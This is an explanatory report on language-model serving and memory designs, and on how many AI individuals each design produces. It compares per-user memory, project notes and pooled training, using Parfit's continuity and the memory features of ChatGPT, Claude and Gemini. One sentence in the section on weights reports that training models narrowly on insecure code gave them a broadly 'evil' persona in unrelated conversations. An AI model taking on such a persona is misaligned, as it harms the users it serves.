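# AI memory designs and the individuals they would produce

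## How deployed language models work and what could count as one AI

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot for help with a ward rota at the same moment that a student asks the same chatbot for an essay outline. Both receive replies in the same polite, careful manner. A week later, the nurse returns with another rota. How many AIs have the nurse and the student talked to?

If two people have three conversations with a chatbot between them, the number of AIs involved depends on what is counted. There could be one, since a single trained model produced every reply, two if each person has their own AI, or three if each conversation counts separately. An engineer who traced the requests through a data centre might find a dozen machines at work. The chatbot's use of the word "I" does not settle which count is right, because the word could refer to several things. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied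 Being* (2025) lists some of them, including the abstract model, all the copies now running, the copy serving the current user, and the model together with the suspended state of one particular conversation.

An individual here means anything we can count and track over time, such as a company or a river. Whether an AI individual is conscious or has interests is a separate question. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) points out that even someone who treats a model's beliefs as a useful fiction has to say which outputs belong to the same believer. Anyone who wants to hold an AI responsible for last week's advice has the same problem.

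### Weights, context and instance

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From a run of tokens it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A short program picks one and adds it to the end, and the computation starts again. In symbols, the model supplies

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ ; θ)

where θ stands for the weights, the numbers learned in training that fix how the model responds. A large model has billions of them. The tokens so far, x₁ to xₜ, are the context. The context holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, and any files or notes that the surrounding software has added. Apart from the element of chance when the program picks a token, nothing else bears on the reply. Whatever carries over from an earlier conversation has to arrive either through the weights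 or through the context.

An instance is one running conversation or task with its own context. Beckmann and Butlin call this a virtual instance, to distinguish it from the physical processor that runs the model. If the nurse starts a fresh conversation on her return, the story contains three instances, which share the same weights but have different contexts.

They also share a character. After the initial training on general text, developers train a model further to produce the replies of a helpful assistant, and the system prompt adds detail. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the model by default works by predicting how this assistant would behave. Much of the character is therefore stored in the weights, and further training can change it in every conversation at once. They cite cases in which training models on the narrow task of writing insecure code gave them a broadly "evil" persona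 in unrelated conversations. Users learn to recognise a character across conversations, but *This Is So Claude!* (2026) argues that a user who says a reply sounds like Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has not thereby picked out any technical unit. The character also does not help to distinguish the nurse's AI from the student's, because the nurse and the student met the same one.

### Many conversations on one copy of the weights

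The processors that run a large model are expensive, and reserving one for each customer would waste most of their capacity. Providers instead load a copy of the weights onto a group of chips and process many people's requests together, which engineers call batching. At every step, each chip must move the weights from its memory to its computing units. If thirty conversations are waiting for their next token, moving the weights once can serve all thirty. After each step, finished requests leave the batch and new ones enter.

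*Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows how this divides up a chip's memory. When a model with 13 billion weights runs on a 40-gigabyte chip, the weights take up about 65% of the memory and stay unchanged. Close to 30% goes to the key-value cache, which holds the intermediate results the model has computed for each conversation's tokens and uses for every later token. In one model of that size, the cache takes 800 kilobytes per token, or about 1.6 gigabytes for a request of 2,048 tokens. The system allocates that space when a request arrives and frees it afterwards. The same chip may therefore produce the nurse's next word and the student's in the same step, using the same weights and a separate cache for each conversation.

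The nurse's next reply may also come from a different chip. Plain load balancing spreads a conversation's turns across a cluster, and each time the receiving machine must recompute the cache for the whole history. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes a service that avoids this by keeping each conversation on one machine as long as that machine stays healthy. OpenAI's routing is looser. According to its developer documentation, cached states are stored on individual machines and routing depends partly on current load, so a request may go to a machine without the cache.

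In *Routing and Cache Retention for Multi-Turn LLM Inference*, Miao, Nie and colleagues (2026) weigh sending a request to the busy machine that holds its cache against rebuilding the cache on an idle one. They tested their routing rule on software-engineering agents, with 16 copies of a model on 128 chips and up to 4,096 sessions at once. The machine that received a request still had between 91% and 97% of the reusable earlier text in its cache and had to recompute the rest. A single service can also run on several makes of chip. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it runs Claude on Amazon, NVIDIA and Google chips.

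Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compares this arrangement to an agency of writers who are clones of one another. A customer sends in a line of dialogue, and whichever writer is free supplies the next. Shiller labels many of the technical details educated guesses, and caching has made full recomputation rarer than his main text supposes. The comparison still holds, because every machine has the same weights and works from the same transcript, so changing machines makes no difference to the conversation beyond some delay and rounding. Counting each machine as one AI would split the nurse's conversation among several AIs and group part of it with the student's, so the machine is a poor unit for counting AIs.

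### What a conversation leaves behind

If the model's weights are fixed and the service has no memory feature, a finished conversation leaves nothing behind that could affect the next one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface through which developers use Claude is stateless by default, so the developer's software sends the full conversation again with every new message. Between messages, the application stores the transcript and the model keeps none of it. A developer can also write Claude's earlier replies by hand, and the model continues from there.

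If the nurse reopens the old conversation when she returns a week later, the application sends the stored transcript and the exchange resumes where it left off. If she starts a new conversation, the model begins with the same weights, but its context contains none of her earlier messages. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* notes that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights either.

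Caching a model's states between requests saves computation but gives the model no information beyond what is already in its context. OpenAI keeps cached states on its recent models for at least 30 minutes by default, and for at least 12 hours at a higher price. A later request can use them only if it starts with exactly the same tokens, so the new context already contains the information.

Memory features work around the limit by storing text about a user and placing it in later contexts, without changing the model's weights. Transformer likens a model with these features to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

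### Learning in context and learning in weights

Suppose the nurse mentions that her ward calls the night shift "the long". The model then uses the phrase correctly for the rest of that conversation. This is learning in context, which takes effect immediately and lasts only as long as the context. Learning in weights means training the model further on the fact. Every conversation that runs on the updated weights, including the student's, could then reflect it.

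*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) compares learning in context with learning by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Let D be the material to learn and Q what the model must later predict. In context, the model turns D into a memory Z, which for current language models is the key-value cache, and predicts Q with its original weights: p(Q | Z ; θ₀). Fine-tuning uses D to change the weights, and the model then predicts Q without D in its context: p(Q | ∅ ; θ(D)).

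The routes differ in what the model can do with the material afterwards. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports tests with datasets built to share nothing with what the models had already learned. Given the same data, models generalised more flexibly from the context than from fine-tuning. There were exceptions, as fine-tuned models could sometimes reverse a relation they had seen in only one direction if it belonged to a larger structure of knowledge. Generalisation from fine-tuning also improved when the training data included inferences a model had drawn in context. For now, a lesson moved from the context into the weights tends to lose some of its usefulness unless someone prepares the training data carefully.

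Continual learning is a model's ability to keep updating what it has encoded after its initial training, based on what it encounters in use. Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that no laboratory had yet released a general-purpose model that did this through everyday use, although the coding company Cursor was already updating a specialised model several times a day.

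One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model trains on new data. The same weights serve many skills, and training on a new task adjusts them to improve that task without protecting the others. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a small model of two million weights on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1000. As the model learned each task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) found that even teaching a model individual facts by ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on unrelated tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Scores also fell with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones.

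Marek and colleagues eliminated this forgetting in their small model with a technique called replay. Before each new task, they had the model generate examples of its old tasks, then mixed these into the training. Replay also prevented almost all forgetting when they taught a hardware description language to a released model with about a billion weights. But a model whose weights already hold nearly as much as they can must lose something to learn more, even with replay.

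Some forgetting is also less permanent than it looks. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of invented biographies, then on new people whose details overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered even though the model never saw those biographies again, and later declined permanently. They traced the collapse to a shift of all the old representations in a common direction, which made the facts inaccessible but didn't erase them. Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones people use. It suggests that forgetting is an engineering problem with partial solutions, but it doesn't show how well those solutions would work in a model that keeps learning from millions of users.

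### Why memory bears on the count

The link between memory and the counting of persons goes back to John Locke. In a chapter added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, he held that a person's past includes exactly the actions they are conscious of as their own, even if their body has changed since. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) uses a looser relation, psychological continuity. Memories, lasting beliefs, character traits and intentions later carried out connect a person at one time with a person at another, and overlapping chains of strong connections make up this continuity. A woman of eighty who has forgotten being ten is still continuous with the child through the years between.

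Within one conversation, a language model has many connections between token positions. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that when Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model, predicts the token after the hundredth, it draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 positions). Without a memory feature, there are no such links between the nurse's two conversations. They share a character, but the student's conversation shares it too. A single stored note about her ward would connect her two conversations to each other but not to his. David Chalmers, in the abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, accordingly associates the AI we talk to with a thread of conversational memory.

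Parfit also stressed that continuity can branch, so that two later people might both continue one earlier person. This branching is only a thought experiment for humans, but it happens in software whenever two instances start from the same notes.

### Three possible outcomes

If what the nurse and the student teach the chatbot goes into one shared set of weights, the result is a *global learner*, a single model that keeps changing in response to everyone's use. The answer to the opening question is then one, based on shared memory as well as shared origin. Transformer raises the prospect that a single model of this kind could in theory learn every job in the digital world. To do so, it would have to learn new jobs without forgetting earlier ones.

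If memories stay with the account that produced them, each user has a *per-user lineage*, a series of conversations connected by the memories in that account. The nurse's two conversations belong to one lineage and the student's to another, so the count is two. The memories can be plain text placed in the context of an otherwise identical model. They could also be stored in weights. Wilf-Townsend expects that if models develop according to how individuals use them, there will be at least as many models as users.

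A *persisting agent process* is identified by the piece of work it carries on. Suppose the nurse's hospital has an agent maintain its rota software, and for months the agent carries its goals, notes and half-finished changes from one session to the next. It is one agent even if forty members of staff give it instructions, and it would remain the same agent if all forty were replaced.

A provider can use all of these memory designs at once. The nurse's account may store text memories while the provider retrains the model's weights every month on everybody's conversations, and the hospital's agent may run on those same weights. The number of AIs then depends on how much the shared weights, the nurse's memories, and the agent's notes each influence each conversation.

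## Classifying memory designs by where memories are kept and who shares them

Two products that both advertise "memory" can produce very different numbers of AIs. One saves a sentence about a user's diet and includes it only in that user's later chats, while another retrains the whole model on everyone's conversations. Four questions are enough to tell such designs apart.

### Four questions to ask of any design

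An AI's memories may be kept in its context, in a text store (files or a database outside the model), or as stored activations, such as a key-value cache saved for later use. They may also be kept in the shared weights or in an adapter, meaning add-on weights such as LoRA's. Where a memory is kept largely determines how easily anyone can inspect or remove it. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rates text and database stores strongest on permissions, records of origin and deletion, and rates memories held in weights or activations weakest on audit and deletion.

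A memory's sharing scope is the set of later episodes allowed to read it, where an episode is one conversation or task run. The scope can be as narrow as one context or as wide as everyone, and it depends little on the kind of storage. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users write standing instructions in a plain text file named CLAUDE.md, and the file's location determines whose sessions read it. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that a copy in the user's home folder applies to all of that person's projects, while a copy in the project folder reaches the whole team. An administrator can also install one for the entire organisation.

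*Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines persistence by how long information can keep influencing computation, because a note can stay in a file until someone deletes it and still have no effect if no search finds it again. A key-value cache preserves fine detail, but its size keeps its useful span short. A small, heavily compressed state can carry some influence from much further back.

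Memory designs differ in who decides what gets written. Claude Code users write CLAUDE.md themselves, but the model also keeps its own notes, based on users' corrections and preferences, and chooses which to save. When a model is trained on pooled conversations, the provider's engineers decide. AI Engineer's *Continual Learning* divides their choice into three decisions: which examples stay in the collection, which ones a training run samples, and how much weight each gets. Users who can edit the notes have some control over what the next conversation will be like, but users whose chats go into a training run have almost none.

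### How published classifications compare

Researchers have mostly classified memory to compare how well it works, and have paid little attention to sharing. One standard scheme comes from psychology. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) recounts that the CoALA framework divides an agent's memory into working memory (what is in the context now), episodic memory (dated past events), semantic memory (facts) and procedural memory (skills). These categories are based on content, so a fact about somebody's allergy is semantic memory whether one chat or a million can read it.

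*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) classifies memory by form, function and dynamics. Form corresponds to where memories are kept, which can be in readable text, weights, or latent states such as activations. Dynamics covers three operations. Formation turns what happened into candidate memories, evolution merges them with the existing store and discards some, and retrieval picks what goes back to the model. An earlier episode can affect a later one only if something from it gets through all three. The paper treats memory shared between agents as a research frontier.

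Zhoubian and colleagues classify memory by representation, timing of updates and persistence. They leave out memory that outside software places in the prompt, which excludes the memory features of most chatbots. They report that an earlier survey, by Wu and colleagues, split memory into personal and system memory, a distinction close to one based on sharing. Han and colleagues ask who decides what to store and whether it lasts beyond the conversation, but they classify permissions under governance.

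*Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, the opening post of a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, lists five parts of an agent that can receive lasting updates: the weights, the context window, memory banks, tools, and the scaffold, which is the program that calls the model. Tools and the scaffold can hold memories too. For example, an agent that writes itself a unit-conversion script has stored a lesson in a tool. For counting individuals, the script is like any other file, because what matters is which later episodes run it. *Continual learning for AI agents* (Chase, 2026), written for LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, lists only three layers: the model, the surrounding program and the context. It also discusses who shares what is learned, and says that an agent can have a memory of its own, though learning more commonly happens for each user, team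 or organisation.

Papers on groups of agents put sharing at the centre. In *Who Remembers What?* (2026), a memory starts with one user u working with one agent a. The system can keep it to u or open it to all users, and keep it to a or open it to all agents, which gives four scopes:

- PAIR, for this user with this agent, such as a request that a wordy agent be brief
- USER, for this user with any agent, such as a preferred document format
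- AGENT, for this agent with any user, such as a mistake the agent tends to make
- GLOBAL, for everyone, such as a defect in a software library

The privacy check applies only when a memory is opened to other users, because no other step exposes one person's information to another. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses similar scopes for an agent, a team and a customer organisation, plus a restricted class with its own rules.

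*Empowering Real-World* (2025) ranks memory by level, with shared memory at level 4 and a group memory that new agents inherit at level 5. Wider sharing would probably not be an improvement for a hospital that keeps one patient's notes out of another patient's chat, even though the ranking suggests that it is more advanced.

### Counting with arrows

The rest of this report counts candidate individuals using a method devised for it. Each episode is a point, and an arrow runs from episode A to episode B when something the system stored because of A can change what happens in B. Each group of connected points, regardless of the arrows' direction, is a candidate for being one individual.

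A model's initial training produces no arrows because it happened before any of the episodes. A user who remembers a lesson and types it in again produces none either, because the memory was in her head. The definition says "can change" because storing a note doesn't guarantee that it will change anything. Anthropic, for example, says that Claude reads its memory files as context and that they are not strictly enforced.

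If we ignore the direction of the arrows, two parallel sessions that branch from the same notes fall into one group because both connect to the session that wrote the notes, even though neither can influence the other. Gustafsson, in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* (2021), examines two human cases with the same structure. In one, a man takes a sleeping pill that will erase his memory of the last half-hour before sleep. The man in that half-hour and the man who wakes up are connected only through the man who took the pill, but we would ordinarily say that he simply survived the night. In the other, surgeons transplant the halves of one brain into two bodies. The two resulting people are connected only through the original person, and it seems wrong to treat them as one person. Ignoring direction would group these two patients together, but requiring links to follow time would mean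 that the man in the half-hour before sleep and the man who wakes up are not the same person.

Both cases occur in software. A temporary chat that reads a user's memories and saves nothing is like the half-hour before sleep, and parallel sessions are like the two patients. The philosopher David Lewis would count a fork as two individuals with a shared past. Gilmore's *Homunculi are people too!* compares them to two roads that overlap until they diverge. The arrow method counts a fork as one group with two branches. Whether the branches are separate individuals depends on the theory of identity used.

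### Reach and specificity

The number of arrows doesn't measure how much each one carries, so two further measures are useful. The *reach* of a memory is how many later episodes it can influence. Its *specificity* is how much detail about the original episode someone could recover from what the system stored. One could test specificity by giving a reader only the stored item and asking ten questions about the conversation behind it.

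A full transcript in a project folder has high specificity and a reach of perhaps a dozen sessions. Training on pooled conversations has the opposite profile. In a simple training step, the weights θ change by

Δθ = −η Σᵢ wᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

where ℓᵢ is the model's prediction error on conversation i, ∇ℓᵢ(θ) gives the direction in which that error rises fastest, wᵢ is the weight given to the conversation, and η is the size of the step. With a million conversations weighted equally, each wᵢ is one millionth. The shares are uneven in practice, because some examples produce larger gradients and, as AI Engineer notes, engineers can sample or weight some more heavily. But a typical conversation changes the model very slightly, and that slight change then reaches every user.

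Pooled training links every earlier conversation to every later one, but only weakly, so both reach and specificity are needed to describe it. It would look like the strongest form of memory if we measured only reach. If we measured only specificity, it would hardly count as memory, even if it taught the model something that now helps everybody.

Designers often make memories less specific so that they can be shared more widely. In *MemCo* (2026), agents keep their cases and reflections in local memory, and only abstract records with enough supporting evidence enter the global memory. One might state that, under certain conditions, a compatible cleaning tool can clean a cleanable object. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) includes a hybrid arrangement in which each agent keeps its own task history while the team shares procedures. Shared memories can still be detailed, as when a GLOBAL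 entry describes a library defect and its exact fix. Removing detail mainly helps protect privacy and make a lesson useful in other cases.

### How strong a link must be

If any arrow is enough to group two episodes, one round of pooled training puts a provider's millions of conversations in a single group. The method therefore needs a threshold for how much connection is enough, as Derek Parfit's account of people did.

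Parfit (1984) used "connectedness" to mean the direct links that underlie continuity. Connectedness comes in degrees. Someone today might have several thousand such connections to someone yesterday, or only one, and Parfit held that one would be too few to make them the same person. Continuity requires every link in the chain to be strong. Parfit suggested that connectedness is strong if the number of connections over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people.

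An agent's notes file shows the difference between strong connectedness and continuity. If each session rewrites the file and keeps 90% of its items, neighbouring sessions are strongly connected. After seven rewrites, fewer than half of the original items remain (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48), and after fifty, about half of one percent. The latest session then has almost no direct connection with the one that started the file, but the two are continuous because an unbroken chain of strong connections links them. If A is the same individual as B, and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C. Continuity also has this property, but strong connectedness doesn't, so strong connectedness can't itself be identity.

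The figure of one half has no special standing. Gustafsson cites Anthony Brueckner's objection that it is hard to see why this number should matter, and Parfit accepted that nobody could plausibly define "enough" precisely. Setting a threshold is even harder for AI systems, because there is no ordinary AI life to calibrate it against, as Parfit could do with ordinary human lives.

That leaves limited room for choice. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, compares persons with nations. Historians can choose when to say medieval England ended, but they have to respect the facts about how its people and political system changed. Similarly, the arrows and what they carry are facts about a design, while the threshold is partly a decision. From here on, an arrow is *strong* if the stored item lets the later episode act on something particular to the earlier one, such as a decision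 or a correction, and *weak* if the earlier episode only shifted the model's general tendencies. Where strong and weak arrows give different counts, both counts are worth stating.

### Twelve conversations

Suppose three engineers use the same assistant. Each has two projects and holds two conversations about each, so there are twelve conversations, one after another.

With no memory feature there are no arrows, so there are 12 groups. With project memory, each project's first conversation can affect its second, which gives 6 arrows and 6 groups. With account memory, each engineer's earlier conversations can affect all of her later ones, across both projects. Her four conversations form six such pairs, so there are 18 arrows in total and 3 groups. If all twelve conversations write to and read from one store, each can affect every later one, which gives 66 arrows and 1 group. Across these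 four designs, the number of later conversations that a note from the very first one can reach rises from 0 to 1, then 3, then 11.

All three kinds of memory could be text in the same database. The count falls from 6 to 3 to 1 only because more episodes are allowed to read each note, so sharing scope should be a separate question.

In another version of the example, the provider uses training instead of a text store. It retrains the shared weights once, after the sixth conversation, on everything so far. Each of the first six conversations can then affect each of the last six, which gives 36 arrows, all probably weak. There is 1 group if weak arrows are counted, but there are still 12 if only strong ones are. If the provider also offers account memory, counting only strong arrows gives 3 groups, and including weak ones still gives 1.

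### One correction in each design

In the first conversation, the assistant reads a pumping station's pressure log as pounds per square inch. The engineer points out that the log is in kilopascals, so the assistant's figures are wrong by a factor of about seven. The assistant corrects them.

Without a memory feature, the correction lasts only for the rest of that conversation, and the model may repeat the mistake in the next one. Test-time training, which changes some weights while the model reads its input, usually has the same result, because the system discards the changes with the context. Stored activations could preserve the whole exchange in detail for any later episode that can load them.

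With project memory, the assistant might write "pressure log is in kPa" in its notes. In Claude Code, only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of such notes load at the start of a session, so a correction further down may go unread. Account memory also carries the lesson into the engineer's other project. If that project has gauges in pounds per square inch, a note that she "uses kPa" would cause the error it was meant to prevent, so a note shared across projects needs to name the log. An adapter trained on her conversations could pick up the same misleading habit, and she couldn't open it to find the faulty line.

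In a store shared by all three engineers, the useful version is probably a fact about the equipment, namely that this make of sensor logs in kilopascals. *MemCo* would require support from more than one case before adding this fact to the global memory. If the engineer was mistaken, her error could reach eleven other conversations. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* records who wrote each entry and how it has changed, so an administrator could trace the error and remove it.

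Pooled training blends her correction with a vast number of other examples. If many users have made similar corrections, the model may start checking units more often for everyone, including people who have never seen a pressure log. Nobody could then tell which part of the habit came from her. With on-device learning, her device could benefit from the correction at once, and the other engineers would receive a weaker version of it when the provider next merged the devices' updates.

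The table lists the designs, and its last column gives the counts for the twelve conversations, assuming that each engineer uses one device and no other memory feature is on.

| Design | Location | Sharing scope | Duration | Resulting individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory feature | Context | One conversation | Until the conversation ends | Each conversation (12) |
| Test-time training | Some weights, changed temporarily | Usually one context | Usually until the context ends | Each conversation (12) |
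| Project notes | Text files | Sessions on one project | Until someone edits or deletes them | Persisting agent process (6) |
| Account memory | Text store | One user's conversations | Until the user or provider deletes it | Per-user lineage (3) |
| Adapter for each user | Small set of extra weights | One user's conversations | Until retraining or deletion | Per-user lineage (3) |
| Shared knowledge base | Text store or database | Every agent with permission | Until someone revises or removes the entry | One strongly linked group (1) |
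| Stored activations | Saved model states | Whichever episodes may load them | From minutes to as long as the provider keeps them | Depends on the scope (12, 6, 3 or 1) |
| Continual fine-tuning on pooled data | Shared weights | Everyone | Until later training overwrites it | Global learner (1 by weak links, 12 by strong) |
| On-device learning with merging | Weights on each device, merged periodically | One user at first, then everyone | Locally until replaced; in the merged weights until overwritten | Per-user lineages (3) that merging links weakly (1) |

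## Chatbot memory features and the per-user individual

Account memory is probably the most widely used design in the table above. ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini all offer it, so per-user lineages already exist in a rough form. How coherent a lineage is depends on what the company stores and which chats can read it.

### ChatGPT's memory from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI launched memory for ChatGPT in April 2024, after a small trial. The first version kept a list of "saved memories", such as a user's job or the format she liked for meeting notes. ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation, and usually only after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) said that deleting a chat would not erase memories made from it. It also said custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, would each have their own memory,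 so a user might have to tell a book-recommending GPT about tastes she had already described to ChatGPT.

The saved list missed anything nobody had thought to save, and its items went out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called "dreaming", which goes through a user's past chats and picks out what to keep without the user asking. For the next year, dreaming supplemented the list because it wasn't good enough to replace it.

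OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a new version in June 2026 that could work alone. It writes a readable summary of topics such as the user's work, hobbies and travel, which the user can correct. It also revises memories as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. OpenAI cut the computation required roughly fivefold, which allowed it to plan a release to free users as well.

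OpenAI compared the three versions on three tests of its own:

| Test | What it asks | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | Does the reply correctly use a fact the user gave earlier, such as which camera she owns? | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Preference adherence | Does the reply respect a known preference, such as vegetarian meals for a vegetarian? | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
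| Staying current | Is the reply right when the passage of time has changed the answer, as when a trip has ended? | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

OpenAI presented the scores as charts, but The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* gives most of the figures in words, and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* adds the 2025 score for preferences. The 9.4% figure comes from a weaker source, AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*, though it is consistent with OpenAI's complaint that saved memories became outdated. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement whether it tested the same model in all three years, so better models may account for part of the improvement. Even in 2026, the system failed about one in six recall prompts and one in four of those that depended on time.

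The 2025 change matters more than any of these scores for counting individuals. With saved memories alone, most chats probably added nothing to memory, so a user's history was mostly unconnected episodes. Once dreaming could draw on the whole chat history, any ordinary chat could affect later ones.

By October 2026, memory could also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT looks for personal context only when that context is likely to improve a reply, and that the summary users can read leaves out some of what memory can use.

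### Claude's and Gemini's versions

Anthropic gave Claude automatic memory in September 2025 for business customers and in October for individual subscribers, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025). Claude wrote a single summary of a user's chats and updated it every 24 hours. Each project, a workspace for chats on one piece of work, had its own memory, which Claude could not read in chats outside that project.

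A few organisations still use that version. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes its successor, which saves short files on separate topics during the chat. If the nurse mentions that the rota is now due on Friday, her next conversation can use the new date. Claude Cowork, which carries out longer tasks such as preparing a budget document, uses the same memory when it runs in the cloud. A chat can therefore influence a Cowork task, and the task can influence later chats.

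The two versions also treat deletion differently. In the old version, deleting a conversation removed its contribution to the summary. In the new one, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the entries from a deleted conversation stay until the user deletes them separately. A lineage can therefore still be affected by a conversation that the user has deleted.

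Gemini has one memory layer that users write themselves, with instructions such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes", and another that accumulates automatically from past chats. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out 'Past Chats' personalization to free users* (2026) reported that the second reached free users in February 2026. Google now offers a memory summary that users can view and manage.

With the user's permission, Gemini also searches their other Google data. One person's emails and photos can exceed the model's context window of a million tokens by orders of magnitude. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes a solution called "context packing", which finds and condenses the pieces relevant to a request and puts them in the model's working memory. The system may mistakenly suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner, or recommend a steakhouse a week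 after the user said he doesn't usually eat steak.

### What reaches the next conversation

In a hypothetical conversation, the nurse spends an hour working on her rota with Claude. She explains that two colleagues cannot work the same shift. Claude's first draft breaks a rule about rest days, she points this out, and they settle on the third draft. She also mentions her bad back.

The next week, Claude's memory may contain the rule about the two colleagues and the state of the rota. It probably has no record of the rejected drafts or of how the conversation went, and the key-value cache is gone. Claude doesn't store health information by default, so its memory also contains nothing about her back unless she has turned on memory for sensitive topics.

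On a paid plan, she can ask Claude to search her old chats, which can bring back passages of the original exchange, including Claude's mistaken draft. Search results are much more detailed than the saved topics, but they affect fewer conversations, because Claude has to run a search in each one.

### Is it the AI's memory or a file about the user?

The Decoder calls ChatGPT's stored text a dossier, and much of it is about the user's job, hobbies and plans. Some stored text may not come from a conversation with an AI. In Venkatachary's example, a man buys heavy metal concert tickets for his brother, and Gemini finds the receipt in the man's email and concludes that he likes heavy metal. Gemini took no part in the purchase, so the receipt can't be its memory of anything. The receipt also produces no arrow in the arrow method, because no earlier episode caused anyone to store it.

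Other entries record events between the user and the AI. Claude took part in the conversation where the nurse made her correction about rest days, and a search of her old chats returns Claude's own words. Similarly, a doctor who has forgotten a patient can read her notes from ten years ago and learn what she decided. The notes are about her own past, even though she doesn't remember it.

One way to tell a file about the user from a record of shared work is to ask whether a different assistant could use the text just as well, as a new doctor can use a predecessor's good notes. Most of what ChatGPT or Claude stores would be equally useful to another company's model, so it is mainly a file about the user, with some record of shared work mixed in.

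The file still connects conversations, and an entry like the one about the two colleagues connects them strongly. But Parfit's psychological continuity also includes character and intentions. The student's Claude has the same character as the nurse's, and the intentions in the file are usually the user's own plans. Almost everything that distinguishes the nurse's lineage from the student's is therefore a fact about the nurse.

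The fact that a chatbot's stored memories are mostly about the user doesn't by itself show that the chatbot is only a store of information, since a friend's memories of you are also mostly about you. But a friend's continuity also comes from her life outside the friendship, while a per-user lineage has only what this one account has stored.

### Temporary chats and project walls

Not every chat on an account both reads and writes memory. A temporary chat in ChatGPT never adds to memory, but the user chooses at the start whether it can read existing memories. A temporary chat that reads them is a branch of the user's lineage with nothing after it. One without access to them has no memory link to any other chat, so it counts as a separate individual even though the same person is typing on the same account. If the user later saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and can contribute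 to memory, so it can join the main lineage after the conversation is over.

Claude lets a user switch memory off for one chat, which then reads nothing from earlier conversations and saves nothing to memory. The chat stays in the user's history, where a search from a later conversation can find it, so it can influence later conversations without having been influenced by earlier ones. An incognito chat stays out of both the memory and the history.

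Projects with separate memories can divide one user's conversations into several lineages. ChatGPT's project-only memory prevents chats inside a project from referencing chats outside it, and vice versa. Claude's current default shares more. Chats in a project can read that project's memory and the user's general memory, but not the memories of other projects, while chats outside any project can read what the projects have saved. Turning off "Use account memory" stops a project from sharing memory in either direction.

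In the twelve conversations from the previous section, the three engineers' six projects still form six groups under Claude's default, because no project can read another's memory. If each engineer then asks Claude one question outside her projects, and that chat draws on what both have saved, the six groups become three. Each engineer's two projects now belong to the same group, even though neither has influenced the other. If the outside chat also writes something it learned from one project into her general memory, the other project can read it, and the first project can then influence the second.

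### Simultaneous chats and edited memories

A user can have one chat open on her phone and another on her laptop. Under Claude's old daily summary, both would start from the same text, and neither would contribute to a new chat until the next update. The new version shortens the delay, but Anthropic promises only that a change will be available in the next conversation. Two chats already under way may continue without information from each other.

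The next day's chat can read what both conversations saved, so the two branches rejoin, which human beings don't do. On David Lewis's view of forks, the two individuals would share a future as well as a past. The arrow method puts both conversations in a single group. Anyone who dislikes that can count them separately while they run, but then an ordinary user may create and merge individuals several times a day.

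Users can also edit the memories that later chats draw on. If the nurse changes an entry about her ward, every later conversation gets the changed version. An entry she types into the settings herself adds information without linking an earlier chat to a later one. Deletion is less straightforward. In ChatGPT, "Don't mention this again" reduces references to a fact but leaves its source in place, and removing the fact may require deleting the memory, the original chat and any file that contains it.

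Claude's "Reset memory" permanently deletes all of a user's memories, including those of her projects. That would end most of the lineage, though search may still find her old chats. Turning off ChatGPT's memory leaves her past chats in the history, and ChatGPT may form new memories from them if she turns memory back on. By contrast, conversations she has while Claude's memory is paused never enter it, even after she resumes it.

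Companies can change the memory too. When Anthropic moved users to the new system, it let them export their old memory until 9 September 2026 in case something had been lost. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user objects to the 2026 summary because they had been using saved memories as a "lightweight configuration layer". This user treated the old list more like a settings file than a set of recollections, and valued it mainly for control over the exact wording.

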